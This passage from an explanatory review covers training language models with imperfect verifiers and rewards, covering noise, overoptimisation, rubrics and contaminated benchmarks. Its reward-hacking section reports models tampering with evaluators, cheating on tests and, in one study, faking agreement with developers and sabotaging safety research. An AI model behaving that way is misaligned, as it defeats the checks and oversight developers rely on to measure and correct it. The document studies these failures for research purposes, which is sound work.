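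He also expects the obstacle to shrink, and says computer use "may soon be solved" once models can build accurate copies of applications themselves. *UI-Mate* (2026) takes a step in this direction with a system that generates computer tasks together with their verifiers. Each verifier must return 0 before the work begins and 1 on an example of the finished state. This check has the same weakness as the gold-patch check for code, so a further stage tests whether the verifier matches the instruction.

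Some tasks can't be copied in this way. Building a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign involves people whose reactions no simulator reproduces reliably, and the result may take years. The laboratories are betting that training on enough repeatable tasks will produce general skills that also work on tasks like these. Patel doubts that the skills will carry over that far. He cites a comment by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models can get worse when handling longer contexts than they saw in training. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks may not transfer to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

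In science, it can take a long time to find out whether a hypothesis is right. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit, and the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 observers found Neptune almost exactly where he had predicted. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so astronomers proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and Mercury's orbit wasn't explained until 1915, by Einstein's general theory of relativity.

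The reasoning was much the same in both cases, so a judge at the time would have had little basis for rewarding it in one and not the other. A failed search would not have settled the matter quickly either, because a planet might be too small for existing telescopes. Similarly, in 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that atomic weights were whole numbers, but chlorine's turned out to be about 35.5. Roughly a century later, chemists learned that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, and that Prout had been partly right.

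Much scientific work can be checked faster than this. A model can practise proving theorems, running simulations or predicting the results of experiments that people have already done. But it can't easily practise choosing between broad theories before the decisive evidence exists.

### Whether unverifiable skills level off

Ord guessed in June 2026 that AI would keep improving at skills without a verifier but would level off at a lower point than it would at skills with one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from the same month, is more optimistic about progress in general. It projects that, if the current trend continues, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks.

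The two predictions could both be true. The trend describes the length of tasks that models can complete, and researchers measure it mostly on software and similar tasks with clear criteria for success. Models could learn to finish weeks of such work without getting much better at judging which projects are worth doing. The disagreement is over whether the trend also applies to work without clear criteria.

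Existing results can't settle this, because at any one time a skill with a lower ceiling looks the same as a skill that is a year behind. Settling it would require testing several generations of models on pairs of tasks that take people equally long, one scored automatically and one that only experts can grade. The experts would have to grade without knowing which model or person produced each answer. If Ord is right, the expert-graded results should flatten while the automatic scores keep rising. If the trend applies to both, the expert-graded results should keep rising too, perhaps with a steady delay.

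Developers would also need to disclose which tasks resembled their training environments. If a company had trained its model on legal advice using a good rubric, the rubric would have acted as a kind of verifier, so continued progress in legal advice would be weak evidence of progress in skills without a verifier. The experts would also need to agree with one another, because if they often disagreed about which answer was better, the scores could flatten even while the models kept improving.

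## What optimisation does to a flawed reward signal

Tests, rubrics and judges all accept some bad answers and reject some good ones. Training may average these errors out, or it may lead the model to trigger a rare error in most of its answers. *Checking the Checkers*, which surveys 58 studies, concludes that the result depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger its errors.

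### Random errors

Suppose a verifier errs at random, so that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing and every correct one the same chance of failing. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO learns in this case. Their main quantity is

J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate).

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference, 0.7, is called J. While J is above zero, correct answers get the higher average advantage, and the model gradually comes to produce them almost exclusively. At zero the verdicts carry no information, and below zero, training makes the model worse. In this theory, a lower J slows learning but doesn't change the final result as long as J stays positive. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with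 artificially corrupted rewards, and accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Errors with the same J are not equally harmful, though. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the trained model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

A hard problem shows why this might happen. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts are correct. A verifier that rejects 70% of correct answers and every wrong one accepts 6 attempts, all of them correct. A verifier that accepts every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones accepts 706, of which 20 are correct. J is 0.3 in both cases, but under the second verifier nearly all the reinforced attempts are wrong, and correct ones are favoured only on average over many attempts. The asymmetry should reverse on easy problems, because false negatives then penalise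 many correct answers, but the model has less to learn from those problems.

Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and 75.9% when they flipped none. At 50%, where J is zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4, so the theory is incomplete. A company with a fixed training budget may also never reach the point where the slower run catches up.

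Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, compared rule-based rewards with rewards from a language-model judge. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Rule-based rewards raised the average from 25.2% to 41.1%, while the judge's rewards raised it only to 29.6%. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in the group's tests on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The language model made both kinds of error more often, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false positives.

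If developers know the error rates, they can correct for them. Cai and colleagues subtract the false positive rate from each verdict and divide by J. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, an accepted answer counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14, which average to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Developers have to apply the correction after GRPO computes its advantages, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel an earlier correction.

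A second version of the correction needs only the false negative rate. Cai and colleagues estimated this rate during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers. This raised the average to 43.1%. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the method failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, and that nobody had tested it on false positives that a model can exploit.

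### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real verifiers rarely err at random. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audited mathematics verifiers and found that their false negatives were highly systematic, and that trailing full stops and line breaks accounted for most of them.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic reward errors by training models to add and subtract decimals. A program can check the answers perfectly, so they could introduce one kind of error at a time and still measure the model's true accuracy, which reached 85.6% with correct rewards.

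| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| random errors, at rates of 20% or 50% | slower learning, mostly with a similar final result |
| rejects correct answers in a common format | slower learning, similar final result |
| accepts answers that are nearly right | stalls below the normal level |
| accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | stalls at 64.3% |
| accepts any answer containing "python" | falls to 0.6% |

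A model can avoid a systematic false negative without losing anything by dropping the rejected format, after which its rewards are correct. A systematic false positive does lasting damage because the reward doesn't discourage the model from triggering it. In the runs where the verifier accepted nearly right answers, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The attempts in each group then nearly always received the same reward, which left the model little to learn from.

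The two keywords had such different effects because a model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, whereas attempts containing "python" tended to replace the calculation with code the model couldn't run, followed by an invented result. Rewarding "python" therefore also rewarded guessing.

The verifier's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even if the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at first. The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much of an advantage the trigger gave. For example, a keyword that worked only half the time did not take over. *Checking the Checkers* also reports that using a perfect verifier on every tenth step turned the stalls into delays, but preventing collapse required one on every second step.

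A strict program that rejects many correct answers may be safer for training than a judge that agrees with people more often, if the judge has a weakness that the model can learn to exploit. The experiment used one arithmetic task and artificial errors, but verifiers with natural errors have produced similar results. *Checking the Checkers* reports that 5 of 10 mathematics training runs against one judge collapsed. Fine-tuning the judge on its known weaknesses prevented the collapses, though a fresh search still found new weaknesses.

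### Random rewards and contaminated benchmarks

If J is zero, a model should learn nothing. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported an apparent exception. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

With random rewards, every attempt has an average advantage of zero, so reinforcements and penalties should cancel out. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, which upsets this balance in favour of what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which helps with these problems, and training strengthened this tendency.

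*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offered a different explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

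Contamination may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are, and its authors believe their training data does not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's. *Checking the Checkers* also cites gains in models from other families.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the problems with strings of random tokens. It trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards, presenting the strings either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The two versions gave sharply different results, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Random tokens contain no problem to remember, so the paper suggests that the instruction can still draw out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

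Random rewards did raise Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500, as *Spurious Rewards* reported. This doesn't show that correct rewards are unnecessary, because they raised the score more and were the only kind that worked reliably on clean problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* makes a strong case that MATH-500 is a bad test for Qwen2.5-Math, but it doesn't rule out that random updates sometimes bring out a real ability, as the opening word "Alright" did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

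The contamination affects many more papers than these two. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Any RLVR result for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 or AIME 2024, including Cai and colleagues' results, needs a comparison run with random rewards. They also tested a Llama model, and rule-based rewards raised its average only from 12.6% to 15.9%.

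### Training too long against a proxy

An informative reward can still mislead a model that trains on it for long enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models to predict its scores, and then trained language models to maximise the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising during training, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

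If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score in reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where α reflects how good the reward is at first and β how quickly it goes wrong. If α were three times β, for instance, the true score would peak at a d of about 7 and be back where it started at about 20. Training further would leave the model worse than if it had never been trained.

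Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading each answer. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so developers don't use it for every training attempt.

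Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. If one judge were just more generous than the other, the gap between their scores would stay constant, and one wouldn't fall while the other rose. The stronger judge could still have weaknesses of its own that changed as the model did, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers, which had become more uniform and template-like.

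They blame the decline partly on the rubric never changing. Criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts, so a shortcut that satisfies one of them earns reward on all those prompts at every step. Their remedy, rubric dropout, omits a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step. All attempts at a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, because GRPO would otherwise compare scores on different scales. Scale Labs calls it a one-line fix with virtually no overhead.

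Near-duplicate criteria weaken the remedy. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

| Qwen3-8B, graded by the stronger judge | Medical: best | Medical: late average | Science: best | Science: late average |
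|---|---|---|---|---|
| full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| about 30% left out | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| about 50% left out | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The late averages cover steps 400 to 600. Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. On science questions, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing to step 600 with dropout. But to find the peak, a developer has to pay for a better judge or for people to evaluate the model. Dropout is useful mainly when the developer can't check often enough or wants to train for longer.

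A better judge doesn't fix a faulty rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies faults in both the judge and the rubric, and *Checking the Checkers* summarises an experiment with a strong judge whose errors did not grow during training. Even so, judges who graded without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. *Chasing the Tail* argues that the main weakness is at the top of the scale, where a reward fails to distinguish excellent answers from very good ones. That would explain why the trouble starts late, after the model has stopped producing obviously bad answers.

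Training with an exact check of correctness can still go wrong if developers add a second reward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, tested rewards that favour short answers. Under one of these rewards, the average MATH-500 solution shrank from 536 tokens to 291, but accuracy fell from 78.2% to 63.4%, even as the reward rose steadily during training. The researchers avoided this by scoring conciseness only when the answer was correct, so a short wrong answer received no reward.

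### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward by satisfying the verifier without fulfilling the purpose of the task. The keyword experiments and the late stages of rubric training are mild examples. Agents have more opportunities to do this because they can often inspect or change the software around them. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test of 13 frontier models on tasks graded by scripts, in which the share of cases where a model exploited the grader ranged from 0% to 22.3% across models.

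A test score alone can't show whether an agent solved a task or exploited a fault, especially as the tests in coding benchmarks are often faulty. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes coding tasks so that the tests contradict the description. An agent that follows the description must fail, so every pass counts as cheating. The cheating rate depended partly on the set-up, including the wording of the prompt and how much access the agent had to the tests.

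Reward hacking can take time to appear. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which a model could tamper with its own evaluator. Early attempts at tampering failed and became rarer, but later ones succeeded and tampering became the dominant behaviour. This happened most readily when honest work seldom earned a reward. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking in 99.9% of its attempts and actually solving 1.2% of its programming problems. Hard tasks are therefore risky because they provide few honest successes to reinforce and their verifiers are often weaker.

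A model that learns to cheat on one task may also behave worse on others. Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Its researchers gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, through synthetic documents or prompts, and trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to hack. In tests unrelated to passing a grader, it also cooperated with malicious users, feigned agreement with its developers' aims and tried to sabotage safety research.

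Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Three measures worked better:

- preventing the hacks in the first place;
- using more varied situations in safety training;
- telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting.

With the last measure, the model still hacked, but the bad behaviour didn't spread. The rewarded actions were much the same with and without the permission, so they can't explain the spread on their own. The spread more likely depends on what the model has learned, presumably from human text, about the sort of agent that cheats when told not to. Because the researchers told the model about the hacks, the experiment shows that hacking can have these effects but not how often they arise in normal training.

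Making graders harder to exploit seems the most practical defence. *Checking the Checkers* reports one case where this cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% while agents completed just as many tasks. Another approach is to identify a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies hacking, then reduce the advantage assigned to attempts that show it strongly. In Phi-4-mini, this cut hacking from 99.9% to 24.9% of attempts and raised real success from 1.2% to 12.0%. Rewarding models for honest self-report could reveal some of the remaining hacking.

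### Correct answers with idle reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding only final answers still favours correct reasoning. Their argument assumes that the answer depends on the written reasoning, an assumption that Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

They measured causal importance by cutting the reasoning short at each token and recording how likely the model was to give the same final answer. The score is zero if the answer is as likely with no reasoning as with all of it. They measured sufficiency by removing the answer from the reasoning and giving the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning is sufficient if GPT-4o mini reaches the same answer both times.

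They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzles and other exercises. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model's answer was in effect fixed before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

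In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues confirmed that some of this reasoning was unnecessary by training the model to answer without it. This model did about 5 points better on average than the one that reasoned on tasks where both measures had ended up low, but about 18 points worse on the others.

These results support the commenters who doubted Byrnes's inference from readable reasoning, because text that barely affects the answer can stay readable even if training changes the model a lot. However, Yu and colleagues trained a small model on short exercises, many of which it could learn to do without writing anything down. A model is probably less able to work out long mathematical proofs that way.

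Imitation was a good remedy. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers, before applying RLVR. With 64 examples, causal importance after RLVR was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them. With 512 examples, sufficiency rose from below 0.1 to about 0.75. The larger sets of examples also raised final accuracy from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning, without examples or any loss of accuracy, but it didn't reliably help on tasks the model could hardly ever solve.

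### Whether imitation avoids these faults

Plain imitation has no reward to exploit. If 5% of the training examples contain a certain error, a model that imitates them perfectly makes that error 5% of the time, and longer training does not push the rate higher. In reinforcement learning, an error that starts out rare can spread to nearly every answer if the reward favours it.

A verifier with a fault in one place still corrects the model elsewhere, whereas imitation doesn't correct the mistakes in its examples. A poor proxy can also mislead developers who use it to judge imitation, as models that copied ChatGPT's style misled their raters.

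The protection also ends when someone selects examples by their success. Suppose 1.2% of a model's attempts are hacks that always pass, and its honest attempts pass 5% of the time. Hacks then make up 20% of the attempts that the verifier accepts. If the model imitates the accepted attempts and tries again, with its honest success rate still at 5%, hacks make up 83% of accepted attempts in the second round and 99% in the third. Every update is ordinary SFT, but the result is what reinforcement learning would have produced. How far an error spreads therefore depends on repeated selection by the faulty verifier, regardless of the update formula.

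Imitation can also introduce hacks that later training amplifies. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which six models learned from another model's outputs, 1.2% of which contained hacking. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to hack within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without such examples also learned to hack, but their performance only stalled. The samples are too small to show that the examples made hacking more common. Removing the hacking examples did prevent the inherited hacking, provided the developers filtered by true success rather than by the flawed reward.

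Developers can inspect a fixed set of examples before training starts, but a verifier's errors are harder to assess in advance because they depend on what the model writes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that, without reference answers, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If that pattern holds during training, a verifier that passes an initial audit could become unreliable as the model improves, so developers would have to keep auditing it on the model's latest answers.
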